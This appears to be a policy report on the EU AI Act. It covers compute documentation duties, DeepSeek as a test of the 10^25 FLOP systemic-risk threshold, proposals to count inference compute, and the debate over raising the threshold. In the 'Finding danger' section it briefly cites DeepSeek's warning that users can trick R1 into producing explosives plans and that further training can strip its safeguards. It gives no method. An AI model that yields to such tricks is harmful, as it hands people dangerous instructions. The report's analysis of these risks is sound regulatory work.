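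Annex IV requires the technical documentation for a high-risk system to include the computational resources used to develop, train, test and validate it, but does not specify a unit. Annex XI, the corresponding list for general-purpose models, gives the number of floating-point operations as an example. The provider of a high-risk system could presumably record hours of chip time instead, which would make it hard to compare companies' figures.

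The record may also omit most of the computation. Many companies build products on a general-purpose model that someone else trained, and the model's provider need not tell them how much compute its training used. A company that fine-tunes such a model for hiring may be able to document only the small amount of compute it added. It can try to obtain the missing information by contract. The amended Article 25, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply.

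### Who has to comply, and from when

The amendments did not change the wording of Articles 13 and 15 and Annex IV, but they postponed the duties these provisions impose. According to the Future of Life Institute's copy, the duties apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the sensitive areas that the Act lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains in a recital that technical standards and the national bodies that would check compliance were late, which made the burden on companies heavier than expected.

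Many systems will remain outside the rules even after those dates. The duties apply to a system already on the market before its date only once its design changes significantly, although systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The amendments also moved machinery into a group of products to which Articles 13, 15 and 17 do not apply directly, so an AI safety component in an industrial robot will follow the rules for machines. Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy shows that, for the remaining products, the Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 where these articles can be replaced by product laws that already protect people at least as well.

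### Computing power for safety staff

Article 17 imposes no duty on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models. The nearest equivalent is Commitment 8 of the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, on who inside the company is responsible for systemic risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses the commitment's three measures.

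Measure 8.1 requires a provider to assign responsibility for overseeing risks, managing them, supporting and monitoring that work, and giving assurance that it is sound. Under Measure 8.2, the people with these responsibilities must have appropriate resources, including staff, money, computing power and access to information, and the provider's management bodies must oversee how these are allocated.

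Computing power is on the list because safety work uses a lot of it. To find out what a model can do, testers may have to run it on thousands of long tasks, repeat the tests after each change, and train versions of the model without its safeguards. They often need the same chips that colleagues want for training the next model or serving customers. If managers always give those colleagues priority, the testers may finish after the release or run only the tests that need little computing power.

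A safety team can cite Measure 8.2 if it gets too few chips, and the AI Office can cite it when asking how a company divides its chips. But the measure requires only an "appropriate" allocation, not a specific number of chips or share of the company's total. A company can comply by moving chips from product development to safety or by buying more for safety, because the measure doesn't limit its total computing power.

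### Capacity rules for banks

EU financial law requires firms to manage their computing capacity. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025 to banks, insurers, trading venues and other financial firms, whose customers can lose access to their money when a computer system fails. Article 7 requires these firms' systems to have "sufficient capacity" to process data accurately, provide services on time and handle peaks in orders or transactions. The systems must also handle the extra load of a market crisis.

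Article 12 also requires all but the smallest firms to keep redundant computing capacity, and the smallest must assess whether they need it. Central securities depositories, which hold the official records of who owns shares and bonds, must have a second processing site far enough from the first that one disaster is unlikely to disable both.

The article "Capacity and performance management" in the technical standards under DORA, also on EUR-Lex, requires financial firms to have written procedures for identifying the capacity their systems need, using resources efficiently, monitoring availability and preventing shortages. The procedures must account for systems that use a lot of resources or take a long time to buy, and both descriptions fit the chips that run large AI models.

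The AI Act and DORA both apply when a bank develops its own high-risk system, for example to decide who gets a loan. Under Article 17(4) of the AI Act, a bank that follows the governance rules in financial law counts as having met most of the duty to run a quality management system. The exceptions are risk management, monitoring after release and incident reporting. Since resource management isn't among them, the AI Act largely leaves it to financial law, while DORA separately requires the bank to manage the capacity of all its systems. An adviser to banks could therefore correctly say that EU law requires capacity management for AI, and a reader might wrongly conclude that the requirement comes from the AI Act, which may explain some of the confusion over the phrase.

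DORA shows that EU legislators can write a capacity duty in plain terms when they want one, and that such a duty sets a minimum. A bank breaks the rule if it has too few servers for a busy day, but its efficiency procedures do not prevent it from buying more.

### Reports from data centres

Data centres are subject to separate rules. Under the Energy Efficiency Directive and the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024), operators must report each year to a European database if a data centre's computing equipment has a power demand of at least 500 kilowatts. Based on figures from Sastry and colleagues, each H100 chip accounts for 1.25 kilowatts, so about 400 chips would reach the threshold. The cluster that Meta used for Llama 3.1 would have a power demand about forty times the threshold.

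The operator must report the site's name, owner and location, the power demand of its equipment, its energy and water use, and how much backup it has for electricity and cooling. It must also report the computing capacity of its servers and storage equipment, according to *energy efficiency directive*, a guide from EUDCA, the data-centre industry's trade association. Operators of colocation centres, which rent out space for customers' own machines, find this difficult because they don't own the machines or have access to them. For the first two reporting periods, the European Commission let them estimate what share of the floor area their figures covered.

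The data-centre reporting requirement is the closest of these rules to compute reporting. The Commission learns the location and rough size of large computing sites from the reports, and each national government can see the figures for its own territory. The public sees only totals, because the figures for individual sites are confidential.

These reports would be of little use for supervising AI, however. The database is meant to help governments plan and to rate how sustainably data centres operate. The reports do not name customers, distinguish AI training from film streaming, or count floating-point operations. They also arrive late, because operators report by 15 May on the previous calendar year. The electricity used for a training run in January 2027 would appear in May 2028, as an unidentifiable part of an annual total.

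### An invented service

A small calculation shows what capacity management involves. Suppose a company offers job-applicant ranking over the internet. Its customers send an average of two requests a second, and each request takes 0.8 seconds of work on one GPU, or graphics processing unit, the kind of chip that does most AI computation. The average amount of work is

2 requests per second × 0.8 GPU-seconds per request = 1.6 GPUs

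One GPU finishes 1.25 requests a second while 2 arrive, so the queue grows by 0.75 requests a second, or 2,700 an hour. Two GPUs can handle the average load, but they are busy 80% of the time and requests arrive unevenly. In the standard queueing model, where requests arrive at random and vary randomly in length, the average wait for a free GPU would be about 1.4 seconds. With three GPUs, it falls to about 0.16 seconds.

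Engineers allow for uneven demand by aiming for a load well below 100%. If this company aims for 70%, it needs

1.6 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 2.3, which it rounds up to 3 GPUs

It adds a spare GPU in case one fails, which makes four. If demand doubles to four requests a second, the same steps give five GPUs and a spare.

Each step in the calculation sets a minimum. The company can buy forty GPUs, and its service will be more reliable. A compute cap would set a maximum. If the company were allowed only three GPUs, it would have to give up the spare, and once demand doubled it would have to turn customers away or let them wait.

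The rules in this section would apply to the company as follows, assuming that it launches the service after December 2027.

| Rule | What the company would have to do |
|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 17(1)(l) | Write down how it obtains the resources it needs, including what it will do if a supplier fails |
| AI Act, Article 13(3)(e) | State the hardware requirements in the instructions, which matters most if customers run the software themselves |
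| AI Act, Article 15 | Make the system resilient to faults, for which the spare GPU is one option |
| AI Act, Annex IV | Record the computing resources it used to develop, train, test and validate the software |
| DORA | Nothing directly, because it is not a financial firm |
| Data-centre reporting | Nothing itself, since four GPUs draw about 5 kilowatts, but the data centre that houses them may have to report |

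Only DORA would require anything like the calculation above. The scale is also far below the 10^25 threshold. If the four GPUs were H100s running at full speed, they would need about 80 years to perform that many operations.

### Reliability without a limit

The best argument for the AI Act's duties is that a shortage of computing power can hurt people. Software that helps a hospital decide which patients to treat first may slow down or stop during an epidemic. An overloaded provider might also switch to a smaller model or spend less computation on each case, and patients would then depend on a different system from the one that passed the tests. Providers that have specified the necessary hardware and planned for failures are less likely to have these problems.

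Most companies already have a commercial reason to avoid outages, so the duties probably matter most where the harm falls on someone other than the customer. An employer may not notice that a ranking service dropped fifty applications on a busy afternoon, but those applicants lose their chance of a job. No provider has yet had to comply with the duties, so it is unknown how much they will improve reliability.

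After an incident, an authority could also use this paperwork to compare the hardware in the instructions with the machines the deployer used, and could ask the provider for its plan for failures. National authorities will supervise most high-risk systems, but the AI Office will supervise many of those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. For these, the amended Act lets officials enter business premises, copy records, question staff and order the company to preserve documents.

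These powers help an authority establish whether a provider had enough computing power and what it recorded, but not whether it should have used less. An official who considered a training run dangerously large could not use Article 17 to stop it, because the article sets no figure for judging a run's size and does not require the provider to announce the run. The largest runs produce general-purpose models, and Article 17 does not apply to these unless someone turns the model into a high-risk system. Even then, the provider's duty is to have the resources the system needs, so complying may well mean buying more chips.

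## DeepSeek and reasoning models as a test of training compute

The Chinese AI company DeepSeek released the language model DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and DeepSeek-R1, a "reasoning" model that writes out long working before it answers, in January 2025. V3 scored about as well as the leading American models of the time, but its training used only about a third of the 10^25 operations at which the EU AI Act presumes systemic risk. R1 added strong mathematical ability with little additional compute. Both models came out before the Act's duties for general-purpose models applied, so they test the threshold itself but provide little evidence of how the AI Office would have used it.

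Erben and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no maker of reasoning models except DeepSeek had shared detailed information about its training methods or how it divided its computing power.

### A third of the threshold

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, but each token passes through only 37 billion of them. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the usual formula gives

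6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

If every token had passed through all 671 billion parameters, the same training would have taken about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, six times the EU threshold.

The reported chip time provides a check on the estimate of training compute. DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million hours on Nvidia's H800, according to Willison's *DeepSeek v3*. That fits the 2,048 chips and 55 days given in *LLMs4All* (2025), a survey of language models. The H800 is a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, with slower links between chips but the same peak speed of about 989 trillion FLOP per second. The chips would have performed 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP if they had run at peak speed throughout. To match the estimate, they needed to average 33% of that speed, which is within the usual range of 20% to 60%.

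The chip-hour check is less precise than it looks because DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in a low-precision 8-bit format, for which the H800's peak speed is twice as high. Against that peak, the usual range gives anything from 4 × 10^24 to 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, so an official who knew only the chip hours could not have ruled out that training exceeded 10^25 FLOP. The first method makes this unlikely, since DeepSeek would have needed about 45 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP with this model, three times what it reported.

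| | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Release | July 2024 | December 2024 |
| Parameters used per token | 405 billion | 37 billion |
| Training tokens | 15.6 trillion | 14.8 trillion |
| Chip time | 30.8 million GPU-hours | 2.8 million GPU-hours |
| Training compute | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Multiple of the EU threshold | 3.8 | 0.33 |

The chip time for DeepSeek V3's final training run cost about $5.6 million at rental prices, a widely reported figure. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* warns against judging the cost of frontier models by the price of a final training run. The AI Act's compute total is incomplete in the same way, since providers may leave out failed experiments. The right number for the law is 3.3 × 10^24 floating-point operations, but a newcomer building such a model from scratch would need more.

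### What the models could do, and the Commission's answer

*LLMs4All* reports that DeepSeek's V3 beat Llama 3.1 on benchmarks and matched OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and it rates R1's reasoning as level with that of OpenAI's o1. But DeepSeek wrote in its own paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), that R1 could not use tools such as search engines and calculators, and that it had improved little on V3 at software engineering.

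Based on these results, there is a good case that V3 and R1 had high-impact capabilities as the Act defines them, even though their training compute was well below the threshold meant to indicate such capabilities.

The Commission conceded the point within months. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said DeepSeek had shown that "frontier capabilities can also be reached with less compute", as quoted in Pinsent Masons' *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review*. He added that the Commission should adjust the threshold over time and supplement it with benchmarks, and that the AI Office could designate models based on their capabilities. In the same statement, he said that many models had probably already crossed 10^25. The Commission would have to lower the threshold to catch models like V3 but raise it to shorten the list of models, and it has so far done neither.

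### Better algorithms

DeepSeek-V3 came out five months after Llama 3.1 405B and scored higher, with less than a tenth of the training compute. Much of the reduction came from its mixture-of-experts design, which lets the model store a lot of information while using only about 5.5% of its parameters on any one token. Better data and training methods presumably helped too, though nobody outside DeepSeek can say how much each contributed.

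Industry-wide figures mostly describe the price of running models, not the compute used to train them. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), a report for the research group Epoch AI, measured the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023 that cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) gives an example of a much steeper fall than the average. In January 2025, scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later it cost about 0.04 cents, a 750-fold drop.

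Other estimates vary widely with the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier work in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems but only 3.2-fold on a harder one. These prices also reflect cheaper chips and competition between sellers, but Roodman and Bye find that the cost of a given score has fallen about six times as fast as the price of computation, so hardware can explain only a small part of the decline. If the models that reach a given score keep getting smaller and more efficient, their training compute can fall too, and a fixed threshold will no longer cover some models with abilities it once covered.

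### Distillation

A developer can also save computation by training a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one. The stronger model writes answers, often with all the working, and the smaller model learns to predict that text, so it doesn't have to find the solutions by trial and error.

Training a smaller model on a reasoning model's output takes very little computation. For R1's own later training, DeepSeek collected about 800,000 examples averaging roughly 5,400 tokens. Most were model-written solutions that it had checked for correctness. Training a 32-billion-parameter model once through a collection of that size would take about 8 × 10^20 FLOP, one twelve-thousandth of the EU threshold. DeepSeek used R1 to train several smaller models, which it published. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, they outperformed the ordinary chat versions of the same models.

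Distillation can also happen by accident. DeepSeek reports that it trained V3's base model only on web pages and e-books, and that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. The base model may therefore have learned from OpenAI's models indirectly. The Commission's guidelines leave the computation behind those answers out of V3's total, so V3 may owe some of its ability to computation counted only for OpenAI.

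### Reinforcement learning after pre-training

R1 got its reasoning ability from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the successful ones more likely. DeepSeek first built an experimental version, R1-Zero, with no human-written solutions at all. It gave V3's base model problems that a program could mark, such as mathematics questions with a single correct answer or coding tasks with tests. For each problem the model wrote 16 answers, and the program rewarded those that were correct and properly laid out. DeepSeek then scored each answer against the rest of its group:

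advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and, ignoring layout, a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. A problem that the model always solves or never solves contributes nothing to training, because all 16 answers score the same.

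DeepSeek repeated this for 10,400 steps of 32 problems each. The model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong secondary-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

The published settings let us estimate a rough upper limit on the compute used in this training. The model wrote about 5.3 million answers. If all had reached the maximum length, they would have totaled about 2.1 × 10^11 tokens. At two operations per parameter to write each token and six to learn from it, the total is about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, or 2% of V3's pre-training. Extra arithmetic for long passages might double or triple that, but most answers were far shorter than the limit.

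Erben and colleagues cite an outside estimate that R1's post-training took about 20% of its compute budget. The two figures may differ partly because they use different units. Chips work far below their peak speed when they generate text, so a small share of the operations can take a larger share of the chip time. On either figure, R1 stays below half of the EU threshold, and its operation count does not reflect the change in its mathematical ability.

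### Inference compute

R1-Zero's answers grew steadily longer during training. The model learned to check its work and try other approaches, sometimes over thousands of tokens. Generating each token takes computation, but once the model is in use, this counts as inference compute, which the Act's training total excludes.

More inference compute can raise a model's score without further training. When DeepSeek had R1-Zero answer each AIME question 16 times and took the most common answer, its score rose from 77.9% to 86.7%. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk by an Epoch AI researcher, describes how reasoning models become more accurate on many tasks the longer they reason. Software that lets a trained model use tools and keep notes can also add to its abilities.

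The effect is visible across the industry. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score on Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of longer thinking at the time of use. The two usually go together, since reinforcement learning teaches a model to make good use of longer thinking.

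### The case against a fixed figure

Critics conclude that any fixed compute threshold will misclassify models in both directions. DeepSeek-V3 fell below the threshold but matched the leading models. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) places GPT-4 above the threshold, but that model dates from 2023 and much cheaper ones have since overtaken it.

Caputo argues that the compute threshold matters more in practice than the word "presumption" suggests. The AI Office has few staff and the Act's other tests are vague, so officials will rely on the one clear cutoff they have. They have also been able to rely on knowing which few companies could afford the largest training runs. If reasoning methods let many more companies build leading models, that knowledge will become less useful.

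Part of this argument rested on reports in early 2025 that pre-training was reaching its limits because good text was running out. But Epoch AI finds that training costs are still rising 3.5-fold a year. Some of that money goes into reinforcement learning, so the trend doesn't prove that pre-training still improves models as much as it used to, but it is evidence against the idea that frontier developers would no longer need very large amounts of computation.

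In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) calls the claim that training compute determines capability "empirically false at the frontier". Ansari gives a hypothetical example of a task that needs a model trained with 10^26 operations if the model answers in a single pass, but perhaps only 10^24 if it can make many attempts. Osogami, another critic of compute thresholds, accepts that training compute predicts the performance and risks of most existing language models fairly well, because they share a basic design and differ mainly in size and data.

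### Finding the frontier

Erben and colleagues recommend using a compute threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models at a given time, as a first filter before closer tests. For that purpose, the absolute number of operations matters less than who is using the most. Defenders of the threshold do not claim that 10^25 operations correspond to a fixed level of ability.

The defenders are largely right on this narrower claim. Erben and colleagues note that developers have tended to put efficiency gains into larger models instead of cutting their spending. DeepSeek published its methods for anyone to use, so a company with ten times as many chips can apply them and should get a better model. *The Price of Progress* finds that the price of running frontier models has been rising 3- to 18-fold a year, even as any given level of ability gets cheaper.

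The timing of DeepSeek's releases also fits. V3 matched models that had been on sale for about half a year, and R1 matched one that OpenAI had previewed four months earlier. An authority that watched only the largest training runs would have seen these abilities first at OpenAI and Anthropic, and had some months to study them before they appeared in a cheaper model.

But the Act's definition also covers models that match the leading ones, so a compute filter still errs when it misses a close follower. The Commission can designate such models individually, and Pinsent Masons thought it highly likely that it would consider doing so for a mainstream app like DeepSeek. Erben and colleagues suggest finding less famous ones by investigating any model that performs unusually well for its reported compute, as V3 did. With this check, a compute filter can identify frontier models with few errors.

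### Finding danger

The same replies are much weaker when the aim is to find dangerous models. Whether a model can help someone build a weapon depends on what it can do, not on how it ranks against other models. Efficiency gains help the largest developers, but they help small developers too. The best open models that run on a single consumer graphics chip trail the frontier by a year or less, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. A capability that brings one model under Article 55 may therefore be available on home computers a year later, in a model whose provider has none of that article's duties.

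DeepSeek's own paper, *DeepSeek-R1*, warns that users can trick the model into producing dangerous content such as plans for making explosives, that better reasoning makes such plans more workable, and that further training by others could remove its safeguards. The company rated R1's built-in safety as moderate, about the level of GPT-4o. This is not evidence of systemic risk in the Act's sense, but it is the kind of risk that Article 55 requires a provider to assess, and the provider of a model trained with 3.3 × 10^24 operations would not have to assess it.

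Designation also helps less here, because it takes effect only after a decision, and anyone could download R1 from the day of its release. Officials noticed R1 because it was famous, but they would have to find the right models among many small distilled ones.

The defenders' best argument about danger is that requiring the largest developers to test their models for dangerous abilities warns governments perhaps a year before those abilities become cheap. Erben and colleagues add that an ability can become less risky as society adapts, for instance when people guarding against misuse get better models of their own. That is plausible for software flaws, which companies can find and repair with the same tools that attackers use, but less so for biological weapons, where a year's notice may not be enough to prepare a defence.

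### Counting inference

An obvious fix is to count inference compute as well. Caputo proposes that regulators monitor it alongside data and new algorithms. A law could count inference compute in several ways, each measuring something different.

The simplest way to count the computation a model uses after training would be to add all of it to the training total. DeepSeek-V3's training total is about 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP below the EU threshold. An answer of 10,000 tokens from a model of its design takes about 7.4 × 10^14 FLOP, so about 9 billion such answers would use up the rest. A service that gave 100 million of them a day would cross the threshold in about three months, even though the model's abilities had not changed. The total would mainly measure the service's popularity. Popularity can matter for risk, but the Act already counts business users directly.

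A limit or trigger for each task would come closer to ability, since a model that may spend a thousand times as much on a problem can often do more. Osogami gives four reasons why this would still fall short for advanced agents, which are models that act on their own over many steps:

- Researchers know much less about how ability grows with inference compute than with training compute, and the relationship varies with the task and the model.
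- Many people can run the same agent on the same problem in parallel, perhaps without knowing of each other, so no single user's total looks large.
- It is unclear where one run ends, because an agent can store results and use them later or pass them to another agent.
- Some agents keep learning while they work, which removes the line between training and inference.

Operations are also a poorer measure of inference than of training, because how fast chips can run a model depends heavily on their memory and the links between them. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

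Osogami would regulate the number of steps an agent may take without a human, rather than computing power. If experience has shown that sequences up to a certain length carry very low risk, the agent may take one more step. This rule is closer to what makes agents dangerous, but someone would have to record what every agent does.

All of these proposals are more intrusive than a training threshold. A provider calculates a model's training compute from its own records, a few times at most, and the figure contains no information about users. Inference happens every time someone asks a question. To add it up by customer, a company has to know who its customers are and keep records of their use, and it may have to read what they wrote to tell a dangerous task from a merely long one. Ansari notes that monitoring individual queries has implications for users' privacy that monitoring training runs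 does not, and that the law on it is less developed than the technology.

Ansari rates twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting the use of models, and finds that fifteen already have a technical basis in commercial products. A second rater checked seven of the twenty ratings and agreed exactly on five. But these methods work only if the company running the model cooperates and the user is not too skilled. None is adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself, and further training can remove any restrictions built into a model.

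Inference rules also depend on a company running the model for its users. Someone who downloads R1 and runs it on rented or private machines sends no queries to DeepSeek, so DeepSeek cannot measure that use. The rules would fall most heavily on ordinary customers of large services and would hardly affect people who run open models themselves, even though a training threshold is most likely to miss small, efficient open models.

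A less intrusive option would be to measure the effect of inference compute during testing. A provider could run its model on the same dangerous tasks with small, medium and very large amounts of compute, and report how the results changed. Officials would learn what longer thinking adds without seeing anyone's queries. Article 55 already requires state-of-the-art evaluation from providers of models with systemic risk, so requiring this test of them would need little new law. The requirement would not apply to a model like V3 until someone identified it as having systemic risk.

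## The dispute over raising the EU threshold

The European Commission can change the 10^25 figure without a new law. Industry, France, Germany and experts who helped draft the EU's code of practice have asked it to raise the figure. An industry submission and the external study by Erben and colleagues propose 10^26. The Commission listed a review of the threshold among its priorities for 2026, but the figure was still 10^25 late that year.

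### The power to change the number

Under Article 51(3), the Commission amends the threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that changes non-essential parts of a law. Article 97 requires it to consult experts from the member states first. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then have three months to block the act, or six if either asks for longer, but they cannot rewrite it.

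Under the Act, the Commission "shall" amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, which Pinsent Masons reads as a statutory duty. But the duty is hard to enforce because the Act sets no date for a review and no test for when an amendment is necessary. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) explains that where a law is silent on timing, the Commission decides when to act.

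The article, as the European Commission reproduces it, gives algorithmic improvements and increased hardware efficiency as examples of developments that might require changing the threshold. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, but cheaper computation is a reason to raise it because it brings less advanced companies above the threshold.

### How many models are above the line

According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-4 was the first model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, in March 2023, and developers announced about two more a month during 2024. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 such models and could not rule out another 22.

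Many of these are educated guesses. Epoch AI rates only nine of its 33 estimates as high-precision, and it gives no number for eight models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For several others, it inferred the training compute from benchmark scores, a method that is wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. When Epoch AI tested the method on models with known totals, it put Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B at 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, but the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, which is below the threshold. The AI Office should have better numbers, because providers must send it their own.

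Only two of the 33 models had estimates above 10^26. They were xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26, although Epoch AI thought the Claude figure could be as low as 5 × 10^25.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that about 10 models would exceed 10^26 by 2026. It also made the following projections.

| Scenario | Cost of the largest computing cluster in 2030 | Models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 | By 2030 |
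|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | about 10 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | about 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | about 80 | 528 |

These counts leave out obscure models and treat all versions built on one training run as a single model, so the law could cover more models.

Reports from spring 2026 leave it unclear how much the number of models above 10^25 has risen. Tech Jack Solutions' *12 AI Models Now Exceed the EU AI Act's Systemic Risk Threshold* (2026) reported 12 in April. A month later, the same publisher's *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026) reported more than 30, under a headline saying the number had more than doubled. Both articles credited Epoch AI, which had already listed 33 models the previous summer. The lower figure may come from a narrower selection of models, and the higher one probably repeats the 2025 count.

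The projections also show that a higher threshold would help only briefly. Raising it to 10^26 FLOP in mid-2025 would have cut the number of models on the list from 33 to a handful, but under the median projection the number would return to about 30 by the start of 2027. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power used in training runs grows about fivefold a year. The largest run it knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, already five times the proposed threshold.

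### Who wants a higher figure, and why

France and Germany want to ease the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Epoch AI estimates that the Paris company Mistral trained its Large model with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and Large 2 with 2.1 × 10^25, so the presumption would no longer cover either model if the threshold rose to 10^26. Epoch AI's list contains no German model, so Germany may have had future ones in mind.

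In a July 2025 statement, the experts who drafted the risk-related parts of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice also called for a higher threshold, according to the summary in MLex's *Experts call for regular reviews, risk priorities for EU's code* (2025). They did not appear to want lighter regulation, since the same statement asked for a dramatic increase in the AI Office's staff, a new team to anticipate developments, and enforcement priorities for new capabilities. They may have wanted the office to examine fewer models more closely.

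Bertuzzi reports that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who supported both a revision of the threshold and a mechanism for rebutting the classification. The Act already contained such a mechanism.

*Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry submission in the German parliament's lobby register, asked for the threshold to be raised to 10^26, ideally before the duties began on 2 August 2025. It called the existing threshold too blunt because it covered less capable models than legislators had intended. It still preferred compute as a measure to the amount of training data, since quality matters more than volume, and to the amount of money invested, which is even further removed from ability. It also asked the Commission to stop counting the computation used to generate synthetic data, which would have lowered the totals that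 providers measure against the threshold. It argued that developers cannot trace which part of a synthetic dataset ends up in the final training mix. The Commission granted neither request in its final guidelines.

Erben and colleagues recommend 10^26 because they think that 10^25 captures too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk, and that the authority should spend its limited capacity on frontier models. Jaime Sevilla, who co-wrote the study, also co-founded Epoch AI, so the study's recommendation and the counts above are not independent evidence.

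The Commission's unit for evaluating models had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). That is about one staff member for each model on Epoch AI's list.

The argument against raising the threshold is that it would exempt capable models as well as outdated ones. Of the 25 models for which Epoch AI gave an estimate in mid-2025, 23 were below 10^26, including GPT-4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4, which were only a few months old. By these estimates, Meta, Nvidia, Mistral, ByteDance and Huawei had no model above 10^26, so a threshold at that level would have removed each company from the systemic-risk class unless the Commission designated one of its models. The existing threshold was already too high to cover DeepSeek's models, and a tenfold increase would exempt much larger ones.

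LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (February 2025) had already reported that new training methods were undermining compute thresholds. Erben and colleagues accept that efficiency gains are a reason to lower the threshold over time, but they add that the authority's capacity and the chance that society adapts to a given level of AI ability may both be reasons to raise it.

Much of the disagreement is about the threshold's purpose, a question their study leaves to the Commission. If the purpose is to show officials what is coming, only the newest and largest models matter, and the threshold should rise with them. If it is to cover every model with a certain level of ability, the threshold should fall as algorithms improve. The Act's definition partly supports both readings, since it refers to the most advanced models but also includes those that match them.

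### What the Commission has done

In July 2025 the Commission's guidelines kept the threshold at 10^25, but the Commission seemed ready to change it. Bertuzzi reported that it would brief member states on its plan at the European AI Board meeting on 18 September. It preferred to keep the change separate from its wider effort to simplify EU digital law. A delegated act would be quicker than a legislative amendment and would keep the threshold out of a negotiation over many other rules.

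The two did stay separate. The Digital Omnibus, which the Commission proposed in November 2025, left the figure alone.

According to LexisNexis, an internal Commission note from February 2026 listed the threshold review among the year's priorities for secondary legislation. The top priority was a procedure, since adopted, for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models. The note "de-prioritised" further criteria for systemic risk, although it was unclear whether that ruled them out for 2026. The Commission was thus planning to reconsider the compute threshold before working on the criteria that might supplement or replace it.

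Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that by 9 April the Commission had still not committed to a change, despite pressure from experts and governments. Bertuzzi expected tens of models to cross the threshold in the following months and saw a conflict between keeping the rules up to date and keeping them predictable. A company that has built a team to carry out the Article 55 duties gains little if the Commission removes those duties a year later, and a company just below the threshold cannot plan if the threshold might fall.

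The European Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still sets the threshold at 10^25, and there is no sign of a change since. But the political mood has shifted. In September the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, called for pacing the development of frontier models (Euronews, *EU's von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models*, 2026). At a meeting of the Act's Advisory Forum on 16 November, the AI Office presented a review of recent developments in capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026). Such a review could supply evidence for a new threshold, which could as easily be lower as higher.

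### Four ways to draw the line

Besides choosing between 10^25 and 10^26, the Commission could let the threshold change over time or give capability tests a larger role. These options differ in how much a provider can know before it trains a model and in how much the authority has to find out.

| Design | What a provider knows before training | What the authority must measure |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed figure | Whether its planned total is above the line | The compute of models near the line |
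| Figure that rises on a published schedule | The same, if the rules state which date counts | The same, plus the growth of the largest runs |
| Line around the 10 to 20 most advanced models | Its own total, but not its rivals' | The compute of every leading model in the world |
| Capability tests | Only a forecast of its score | Performance on tests that are current and comparable |

A fixed figure is the easiest to apply. Erben and colleagues think that a developer typically knows one to three weeks before the final pre-training run begins that a model will exceed the threshold. A company planning a run of 8 × 10^25 FLOP must notify the Commission under the present figure, but would not have to if the figure were 10^26. The authority only has to check totals near the threshold. But the number of models above a fixed figure grows every year, until the authority either neglects most of them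 or changes the figure.

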